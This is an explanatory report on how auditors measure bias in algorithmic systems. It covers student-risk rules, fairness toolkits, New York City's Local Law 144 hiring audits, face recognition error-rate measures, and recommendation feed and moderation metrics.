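The auditor gives the tool a dataset, the system's decisions and a measure, here the share of students classified as high risk. All students start in a single cluster. The tool repeatedly takes the cluster in which the measure varies most and splits it in two, grouping students with similar characteristics. After a set number of rounds, it tests whether the cluster that deviates most really differs from everyone else.

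A search for the largest difference will find one even in random data. The tool therefore forms the clusters on one part of the dataset and tests them on another, assigning each new student to the nearest cluster. It also corrects for testing several clusters. Holstege and colleagues added these steps to an earlier clustering method and found that, together, the steps prevented false alarms in their tests.

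The cluster with the highest share of high-risk students contained more students in vocational education, more who lived near their parents, and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The earlier audit had found the same groups to be at a disadvantage. However, the rules used these same three characteristics, so the tool's result partly reproduced the rules. Only the figures from the statistics office connected the cluster with migration background. Without them, an auditor would have known whom the rules singled out, but would have needed outside knowledge to suspect ethnic discrimination.

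Holstege and colleagues therefore describe the tool as a starting point for human experts. Those experts also have to decide whether any indirect discrimination is lawful, because EU law can permit it if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Four of the seven researchers work for Algorithm Audit, which offers the tool for free. A test on a case where nobody knew the answer beforehand would give stronger evidence of whether the tool works.

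### What practitioners do with the toolkits

Users can make these choices deliberately only if they notice them. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners try Fairlearn and AIF360. The participants had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Their task was to build a model to help teachers decide which pupils needed extra tutoring, using data on about 650 Portuguese secondary school pupils. In an hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits, chose one and applied it while thinking aloud.

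Most of the users copied example code from the documentation, and only one tried to reason through what choosing a particular measure or group might imply. When users copy the example code this way, its settings become the audit's yardstick, so a team that copies from AIF360 may end up with a different yardstick from one that copies from Fairlearn.

The toolkits also influenced what the participants tried to predict. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade. Five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories after seeing that both toolkits supported this better. Sorting requires deciding which grade counts as needing help, and a different cut-off can change every selection rate. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the software.

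Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic, and seven of those tried to make the model fairer by removing or ignoring such characteristics. None of the seven considered whether other information might stand in for them, as the distance to a student's parents did in the Dutch case. Removing the characteristics from the data altogether would also leave the toolkit with no groups to compare.

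A short exercise with eleven people can't show how common these habits are. Practitioners with more time might take more care, but several participants said they worked under the same time pressure in their jobs. In a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of the 24 practitioners who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

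## Applying a measure fixed by law: New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives the auditors of hiring software fewer choices. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios, and must publish them. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The published ratios are not easy to compare, even though the city prescribes the measure, the groups and the comparison, because auditors still decide a good deal about the data and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

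### What an employer must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use the software only if an auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. At least ten business days before using it, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

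The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines that word narrowly. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer is covered if it relies on the software's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit.

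The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the software. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The DCWP doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may commission one audit for all its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

For software that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates impact ratios, always against the group with the highest selection rate. The auditor does this first for men and women, then for racial and ethnic groups, and then for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The DCWP's rule includes a worked example with about 2,600 applicants. These are five of its 14 combined groups:

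| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

A gap can appear in the combined groups even when it doesn't show in the broader ones. In the same example, the ratio for all women is 0.98 and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. But the 0.79 comes from a group of only 17 women, and if the software had selected one more of them, the ratio would be 0.90. The auditor could also exclude this group, because the rule allows the exclusion of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary would still have to give the group's size, its selection rate and the reason for excluding it.

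### The four-fifths rule and the missing pass mark

Neither the law nor the DCWP's rule sets a minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, confirms that employers don't have to do anything in response to the results. In a second worked example in the rule, software scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, yet the DCWP offers the example as a model of how to carry out the audit. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the DCWP doesn't enforce them and passes complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

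Most readers of these audits use 0.8 as the pass mark, as the earlier hiring example did. The number comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and several other agencies adopted on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. Under the four-fifths rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above that threshold. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are significant, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

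*Null Compliance* calls the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason for further investigation. The ratio can be above 0.8 even when rejection rates differ widely. If an employer advances 98 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.82, yet women are ten times as likely as men to be rejected.

### Scores and the median

Much hiring software gives each applicant a score and lets the employer choose the cutoff. The DCWP first proposed comparing the groups' average scores. Under the final rule, the auditor instead finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

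This measures what would happen if the employer advanced half of its applicants, which few employers with hundreds of applicants do. Suppose that two groups of 100 people each apply, and that group A has more of both the best and the worst scores than group B.

| Who advances | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Top 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.43 |
| Top 100 (above the median) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
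| Top 160 | 70 | 90 | 0.78 |

An employer that interviews the top 20 sees nine people from group A for every one from group B, yet can truthfully publish a ratio of 1.00. If it instead rejects only the bottom 40, group A is at a disadvantage.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Local Law 144* while the median rule was still a proposal. They showed that both the old and the new measure give a ratio of 1 when two groups have the same average and median, however much their spreads differ.

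They then looked for the problem in data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models. The company advanced candidates who scored above 50 out of 100, so the researchers could compare the ratio at the median with the ratio at the company's cut-off. They did this for sex and for ethnicity with each model, which gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the two ratios fell on opposite sides of 0.8. In three of those four, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the company's cut-off. With one model, for instance, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off. In the fourth, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the median. The researchers had expected little difference because 50 is the middle of the scale. The errors could be larger for a company that advances only the top few per cent.

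Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One is the average of the impact ratios at every possible cut-off, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They suggest a threshold of 0.8 for both, but the result for candidates of two or more ethnicities passes on the first measure, at 0.83, and fails on the second, at 0.65. Both measures also count cut-offs that no employer would choose, unless the auditor gives the likely ones more weight. Filippi and colleagues accept that using the employer's own cut-off is better when the auditor knows it. The DCWP's rule allows an auditor to add the impact ratio at that cut-off, because the required calculations are only a minimum.

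All four researchers work for Holistic AI, which carries out audits under this law, so they have a commercial interest in what the city asks auditors to compute. But their objection rests on arithmetic that anyone can check.

Small groups cause a further problem because every group's rate is divided by the highest rate. In the "culture fit" example, three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, tying with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75 per cent. If the fourth had scored above it too, the highest rate would have been 100 per cent and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75. The auditor couldn't have excluded these four men, because they made up 2.4 per cent of the 168 applicants. In the larger example, the auditor could have excluded a group of 32.

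### Same measure, different data

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The audits all used the same measure but differed in almost every other way. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stronger audits, but the team has published its data and code.

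| | What the city allows | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Records of real use, or test data if there are too few records | 75% of reports used real records, 16% used test data and 9% were unclear |
| Employers | Records from several employers together | Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit |
| Unknown race or sex | The auditor leaves these people out and states their number | 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants |
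| Small groups | The auditor may leave out groups below 2% | Ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants were often missing |
| Comparison | The group with the highest rate | 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1 |

The ratios above 1 in the last row should be impossible, because no group can have a higher rate than the highest. They arose mostly because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the reference group. Changing that group can reverse a verdict, as it did with the fairness toolkits, so these ratios don't mean the same thing as the others, even though they have the same name.

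Test data can make the calculation meaningless as a measure of how the software treats real applicants. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the DCWP hasn't defined that phrase or set any requirements for the data. In one audit in the sample, for example, applicants' scores came from a random number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

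Pooling records from several employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. A second employer uses the same software with a different cut-off and selects 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women. Together they select 50 per cent of the men and 46 per cent of the women, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.92. The city permits this if the employer gave its own records to the auditor or has never used the software before, and the pooled records don't have to concern the same type of job. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that the audits of HireVue's software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington share some of the same results. If so, a reader who treated the audits as separate evidence about each company would count the same results more than once.

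### How much missing data can change the ratio

Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and in several audits those who hadn't done so far outnumbered those who had. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have. If the software selected *s* of the *n* people known to belong to a group, and *x* people are unknown, the group's true rate lies between

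*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Both limits assume that everyone whose race or sex is unknown belongs to this group. The lower limit assumes that the software rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the city's larger example, the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and 250 people had an unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27, with the rate for white applicants unchanged.

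On this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. That figure takes the worst case for each group separately, and those cases can't all be true at once. When the researchers instead spread the people whose group was unknown across the groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent. In the city's example, the range for Black applicants would then be 0.77 to 0.94, which still includes values above and below 0.8.

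Auditors can't guess applicants' missing race data from their names or addresses, because the DCWP bars inferred data. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors at least report how many of the applicants whose race is unknown were selected by the software. If it had selected 120 of the 250, the worst-case range would narrow to between 0.63 and 1.10.

### What the published ratios add up to

Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. *Null Compliance* had reported that nearly all the audits it examined had ratios above 0.8. Both findings can be right because the first is a share of audits, while the earlier one, as Gerchick and colleagues count it, is a share of individual ratios. They put the earlier study's total at 386 ratios in 13 reports, with 96 per cent above 0.8. That is about 30 ratios per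 report, so the 4 per cent below 0.8 amounts to an average of roughly one per report.

Some auditors added their own verdicts. One declared that tools had "passed" various standards, even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed any standard. Such a pass has no meaning under the law, which also does not require the governance checks in the criterion audits described earlier.

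Comparing reports from different years is about as hard as comparing employers. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones, while others added newer records. Without a version number for the software, a reader can't tell whether a ratio improved because the vendor improved the product or because the auditor used different data. Employers sometimes posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.

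### Employers that posted nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The study does not conclude that the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a report were breaking the law.

An employer with no visible audit might not use such software. It might also give the software's score too little weight to fall under the law, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. It might still be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report where the students didn't find it. Or it might have done the audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell them apart. The study calls this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers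 that visibly comply, but they can't calculate how many don't comply.

The employer's discretion also makes the published audits a poor guide to hiring software in general, and they may make it look fairer than it is. A company with a poor ratio has a reason not to publish it, because doing so could help someone sue for discrimination. The study puts the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. Companies with good ratios have less to lose by publishing.

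### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that the DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

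The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in the sample that Gerchick and colleagues studied. Because the violations are only possible ones, and one company could account for several, the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The DCWP has declined to fully investigate all 17 possible violations, although it may look at some.

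Two public bodies applied the same law to the same documents and reached counts of 1 and 17. Part of the explanation is procedural. DLA Piper reports that the DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Neither body could have caught an employer that failed to publish a required audit, because all 32 companies had published something. The DCWP relies mainly on complaints to find such employers, but three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of bias audits.

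The city's basic rules stayed in place. In mid-2026 DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still listed the 2023 rule as adopted, and in August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal policy group, described the law as in effect. A separate city law, *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

The federal standards the audits rely on are less secure. Local Law 144 takes its categories of race and sex from the EEO-1 report, a form employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing this report, and on 8 December Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commission had voted 2–1 to end the data collection. New York may now have to write the categories into its own rules, because its definition refers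 to what employers must report to the EEOC.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw its version of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The EEOC says the change wouldn't affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. Auditors in New York would still calculate the same impact ratio, since the city's rule has its own formula. But anyone who then judged a ratio against 0.8 would be relying on a convention that the main federal agency for employment discrimination no longer endorsed.

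## Measuring group differences in face recognition

The impact ratio compares how often software selects people from different groups. Software that checks a traveller against a passport photo doesn't select anyone, so auditors compare how often it makes mistakes about each group. It can make two kinds of mistake, both usually rare, and there may be dozens of groups. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine all these error rates into one number, and the system that is fairest by one method may not be the fairest by another.

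### Classifying a face and matching two faces

Classification software gives a single photo a label, such as "female", and an auditor counts the wrong labels. Matching software compares two photos to determine whether they show the same person, and an auditor counts the wrong results.

The best-known evidence of bias in this field comes from two studies, one of gender classification and one of face matching. *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested commercial software that labels faces as male or female. It found higher error rates for darker-skinned women, as Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) note in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. In 2019 NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it had tested varied in accuracy between demographic groups. Neither finding confirms or refutes the other,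 because labelling a face as male or female is a different task from deciding whether two photos show the same person. Finding out whether a passport gate will turn away more Black women than white men requires a matching test.

Matching software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the software declares a match. This gives two error rates:

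- **False match rate (FMR)**: the share of comparisons between different people that the software declares a match.
- **False non-match rate (FNMR)**: the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it rejects.

The false match and false non-match rates correspond to the false positive and false negative rates in the earlier two-by-two table, but they are calculated over pairs of photos instead of people. A false non-match may lock someone out of their own account, while a false match may let a stranger in or lead the police to the wrong person. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, cite three wrongful arrests reported in the United States in the summer of 2020, all of African American men.

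Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches, so neither rate means much without the threshold. Most deployed systems apply one threshold to everyone, and an audit should do the same. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of choosing the most favourable threshold for each group, which makes software look fairer than it would be in use. In the extreme case, an auditor who set each group's threshold to produce a false match rate of 0.01 per cent would find equal false match rates in any software.

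### One set of rates, six summaries

Three summary measures describe the spread of a single error rate across groups. The simplest divides the highest rate by the lowest. Another divides the highest by the geometric mean, which for four groups is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together. The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups and divides by the average rate:

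G = *n* / (*n* − 1) × Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Here *n* is the number of groups, *x*ᵢ is the rate for group *i*, *x̄* is the average rate, and the sum counts every pair in both directions. The factor *n* / (*n* − 1) corrects for a small number of groups, so G is 1 when one group has all the errors.

Three other measures combine FMR and FNMR, with a weight α between 0 and 1 for the importance of false matches:

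- **Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR)**, from the Swiss research institute Idiap: 1 − [α(highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α)(highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]
- **Inequity Rate (IR)**, from NIST: (highest FMR / lowest FMR)<sup>α</sup> × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)<sup>1−α</sup>
- **Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE)**, from Howard and colleagues: αG(FMR) + (1 − α)G(FNMR)

Suppose an auditor tests three algorithms on four groups. Each algorithm has the same FNMR for every group, but the FMRs differ. The weight α is 0.5.

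| Measure | Algorithm A: 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08% | Algorithm B: 0.01, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08% | Algorithm C: 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08% | Value if all groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest over lowest | 8 | 8 | Undefined | 1 |
| Highest over geometric mean | 2.8 | 1.7 | Undefined | 1 |
| Gini coefficient of FMR | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0 |
| FDR | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 1 |
| IR | 2.8 | 2.8 | Undefined | 1 |
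| GARBE | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0 |

Algorithm A is eight times as likely to confuse two people in the worst-off group as in the best-off group, yet its FDR is close to 1, the score for perfect fairness. The FDR depends on the difference between the groups' error rates, which is tiny because the rates themselves are tiny. Even if the auditor gave all the weight to false matches, the FDR would only fall to 0.9993.

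Algorithm B is worse than A for two groups and better for none. Yet B scores as fairer on the Gini coefficient and the ratio to the geometric mean, because three of its groups share the highest rate. None of the six measures shows which group is worst off, so a report should give every group's rate as well as the summary measure.

As with the fairness toolkits, merging groups can hide a difference. If the auditor of algorithm A merged the groups with the highest and lowest rates into one group and the middle two into another, the merged groups would have FMRs of 0.045 and 0.03 per cent, assuming each original group had the same number of comparisons. The highest-over-lowest ratio would drop from 8 to 1.5 and the Gini coefficient from 0.51 to 0.20. Howard and colleagues recommend reporting how the auditor formed the groups and how large they are.

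### Testing the measures on 126 algorithms

Howard and colleagues wanted to know how the combined measures behave with real error rates. They copied by hand the figures that NIST had published in 2019 for 126 algorithms, with an FMR and an FNMR for each of eight groups defined by race and sex. The photos were US police mugshots. The team looked for three properties in a measure:

- Differences in FMR and in FNMR should both affect the result noticeably at ordinary weights.
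- The scale should have recognisable reference points, ideally a minimum and a maximum.
- The auditor should be able to calculate the measure even if one group has no errors.

FDR lacked the first property. With equal weights (α = 0.5), more than 95 per cent of its values were between 0.9 and 1, and they depended almost entirely on the FNMRs. In one example, FNMRs ranged from 1.29 to 6.54 per cent and FMRs from 0.001 to about 0.05 per cent. The fiftyfold difference in false matches accounted for only about 1 per cent of the algorithm's shortfall from a perfect score. Across the dataset, α typically had to reach 0.99 before false matches contributed half of the shortfall. A buyer who set α at 0.5 to treat both errors equally would in practice be ignoring false matches.

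IR responds to both errors, but it has no upper limit and can't be calculated if any group's rate is zero. With equal weights, its values ranged from 2.4 to 26.4. GARBE's ranged from 0.165 to 0.618. GARBE had all three properties, as expected, because the team designed it to fix the faults they had found in the other two measures. The three properties concern only how easy a number is to interpret, not how much inequality is acceptable or whether a false match is worse than a false non-match.

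A fairness measure also can't replace a measure of accuracy, because software that rejected every pair of photos would have the same error rates for everyone. Howard and colleagues plotted GARBE against the overall FNMR and kept only the nine algorithms, out of 126, that no other algorithm beat on both. One of the nine had an FNMR of about 0.22 per cent and a GARBE of 0.54, while another had an FNMR of 0.38 per cent and a GARBE of 0.37. The second is fairer but makes more errors, so a buyer still has to decide which matters more.

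In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) also found that which model looks fairer can depend on the measure used. They asked language models that accept images to compare faces, and set each model's threshold so that its FMR and FNMR were equal. At that threshold, FaceLLM-8B, the only model in the study with special training on faces, had an error rate of 5.1 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent for Qwen2-VL-2B, a general-purpose model. FaceLLM-8B had the smallest gap in FMR between ethnic groups of any model tested, 2 percentage points, but Qwen2-VL-2B had a lower Gini coefficient, 0.059 compared with 0.092.

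### What the ISO standard recommends

Recent papers disagree about whether the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, settles which measure to use. Linghu and colleagues use the corrected Gini coefficient and cite the standard as their authority. Öztürk and colleagues write that the standard doesn't prescribe a single measure.

The standard supports Öztürk and colleagues. ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) offers a difference or a ratio for comparing two groups, and the Gini coefficient or the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean for comparing more than two. It sets no acceptable level of difference, and regulators or buyers who want to set one can use "at least one of the methods". Linghu and colleagues were therefore free to use the Gini coefficient, but another auditor could follow the same standard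 and report the ratio to the geometric mean. For algorithm B, the Gini coefficient is 0.28 and the ratio is 1.7, and a reader can't compare the two.

The published ISO 19795-10 standard puts measures that combine both error rates in a non-binding annex. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) had described them as "now deprecated" in the draft. The drafters kept the Gini coefficient but not GARBE, a way of combining two Gini coefficients that was developed by a team Howard led.

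The standard is stricter about planning. Before testing, the tester must write down which groups and measures the test will cover and what size of difference is of interest. The standard doesn't cover software that estimates gender, age or emotion, so it wouldn't apply to a repeat of *Gender Shades*. ISO/IEC has listed the standard for revision since January 2025, and a new edition could narrow the choice.

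### NIST's current results

NIST hasn't settled on one measure either. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST found no measure perfectly suited to the task, but considered the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean the leading candidate. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a results page with tables last updated in March 2025, shows five measures side by side, including this ratio.

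Another of the five is a Gini coefficient, which NIST describes as the mean absolute difference between groups divided by the mean. Taken literally, that definition would give 0.77 for algorithm A. The corrected formula gives 0.51, and the uncorrected one that Öztürk and colleagues use gives 0.38. A reader should check the formula before comparing Gini coefficients from different sources.

The tables can't be used to calculate FDR, IR or GARBE, which need both error rates at the same threshold. NIST measures false matches on high-quality portraits, at a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.003 per cent. It measures false non-matches on airport photos, at a stricter threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.001 per cent. The false match table also compares 50 combinations of region, age and sex, while the false non-match table compares only regions.

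More recent figures come from a talk by Patrick Grother of NIST in June 2026. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, shows false match rates for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics at a single threshold, which NIST had set to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. These are five of the rates for men aged 20 to 35, each compared with other men born in the same country:

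| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The highest of these rates is about 15 times the lowest, but only 2.3 times the geometric mean. When the algorithm compared men from Poland with men from Ghana, its false match rate was about one in a million. An auditor who paired photos at random from around the world would therefore include many easy comparisons and report a much lower rate. NIST avoids this in its false match table by pairing people of the same sex, age group and region.

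The Security Industry Association objects that such ratios exaggerate the problem. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* acknowledges that in NIST's 2019 tests, FMRs for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, but points out that, outside Somalia, nearly all the country-to-country rates were below 1 per cent. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends partly on how many comparisons the system makes.

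Police and border agencies often search a whole database for one face. Suppose the software compares a photo one by one with photos of 1,000 other people from the same country, and each comparison has an independent chance of a false match. About 4 per cent of searches would produce at least one false match at Poland's rate, and about 48 per cent at Ghana's. NIST cautions that some search algorithms work differently and need their own tests. In a search test that Grother presented, one algorithm returned a false match in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women and about 1 of every 1,300 for East European men.

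False non-matches follow a different pattern because they depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that doesn't adjust for height can photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle. Changes in appearance matter too. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 22.3 per cent of males and 15.5 per cent of females when their stored photos had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Among adults, it recognised men more reliably than women.

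### Testing the whole product

NIST runs algorithms on existing photos, but customers use complete products. Fatima and colleagues tested five commercial products by asking 3,991 people to photograph themselves and their identity cards with their own phones. They counted every wrongful rejection, whether it was caused by the face match, the document check or another step.

For each product, the researchers estimated how far a group's rejection rate might differ from the overall rate by chance, and called the product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside that range. They used this test instead of a ratio or a Gini coefficient. The product they code-named Dingo rejected 15.8 per cent of people overall, with a margin of 5.5 percentage points. It failed because the rates for Black participants and those with the darkest skin were above the range. Another product, Wombat, failed because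 the rate for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants was below its range, meaning that the product worked unusually well for them.

Hedgehog wrongly rejected 53.1 per cent of people but had no group outside its range. Its margin was the widest, at 8.2 points. Margins depend mainly on the number of people in each group, so a smaller study would have wider margins and could pass a product that this one failed.

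## Auditing recommendation feeds and content moderation

Auditors of recommendation feeds, the personalised streams of posts or videos on social media platforms, measure what a feed contains and compare that with a limit or with another feed. An auditor of face recognition can count errors because two photos either show the same person or don't, but nobody can say which video was the correct one for a feed to show next, since people with different interests should see different videos. Content moderation, the removal or restriction of posts that break the law or the platform's rules, does involve right and wrong decisions, but violating posts are so rare that auditors have trouble finding enough of them.

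### What auditors measure

Four measures cover most of this work:

- **Exposure**: the share of items in people's feeds that are of a certain type, such as videos promoting extreme dieting.
- **Amplification**: exposure in the recommended feed divided by exposure in a baseline feed, for instance one that shows posts in order of time.
- **Prevalence**: the share of posts, or of views, that break the law or the platform's rules.
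- **Moderation error rates**: the share of removals that were mistaken, and the share of violating posts that the platform missed.

Amplification depends on the baseline. Suppose political posts make up 6 per cent of a recommended feed, 4 per cent of a chronological feed and 8 per cent of a feed ranked by popularity. Amplification is 1.5 against the chronological feed and 0.75 against the popularity feed, so one auditor could report that the platform promotes political posts and another that it demotes them.

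The prevalence of rule-breaking content depends on whether the auditor counts posts or views. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, prevalence is 0.1 per cent of posts. But if those posts average 10 views each and the rest average 100, prevalence is only 0.01 per cent of views. Counting views better reflects what users encounter, while counting posts shows how much the platform has left online.

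The error rates come from the two-by-two table, with a violating post as the "positive". The share of removals that are mistaken is 1 minus precision, and the share of violating posts that are missed is 1 minus the true positive rate, which platforms call recall. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here because almost all posts are acceptable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists the figures that platforms reported for their moderation software in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported accuracy of 100 per cent but recall of only 52 per cent.

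For users' posts, YouTube reported 98.9 per cent accuracy, 86 per cent precision and 0.15 per cent recall. If all three figures describe the same posts, about 1.1 per cent of them broke the rules, and software that never removed anything would also have been about 98.9 per cent accurate. YouTube reported almost perfect recall for advertisements, so it may have calculated the two recall figures differently.

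### Whose feed the data describe

Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, compare ways of collecting data from platforms. Each describes a different population.

| Method | What the auditor collects | Population it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Content that a program copies from the platform's pages | Items on display under the conditions of the search | Leaves out how the feed responds to a user |
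| Test accounts | Feeds of invented users with chosen ages, interests and habits | The invented users | They imitate real people imperfectly |
| Data donation | What volunteers saw, usually recorded by a browser extension | The volunteers | They may differ from other users |
| Platform data | Records that the platform supplies | Potentially all users and posts | The auditor has to trust the records or find a way to check them |

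Test accounts let an outsider run a paired test, which is the best way to isolate a cause. If two accounts differ only in stated age, say 15 and 25, the stated age probably explains any consistent difference between their feeds. With donated data, the same difference could come from what teenagers and adults choose to watch. But donated data show what real people saw, whereas a test account's feed depends on its script. Even the length of a session can change the conclusion, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026).

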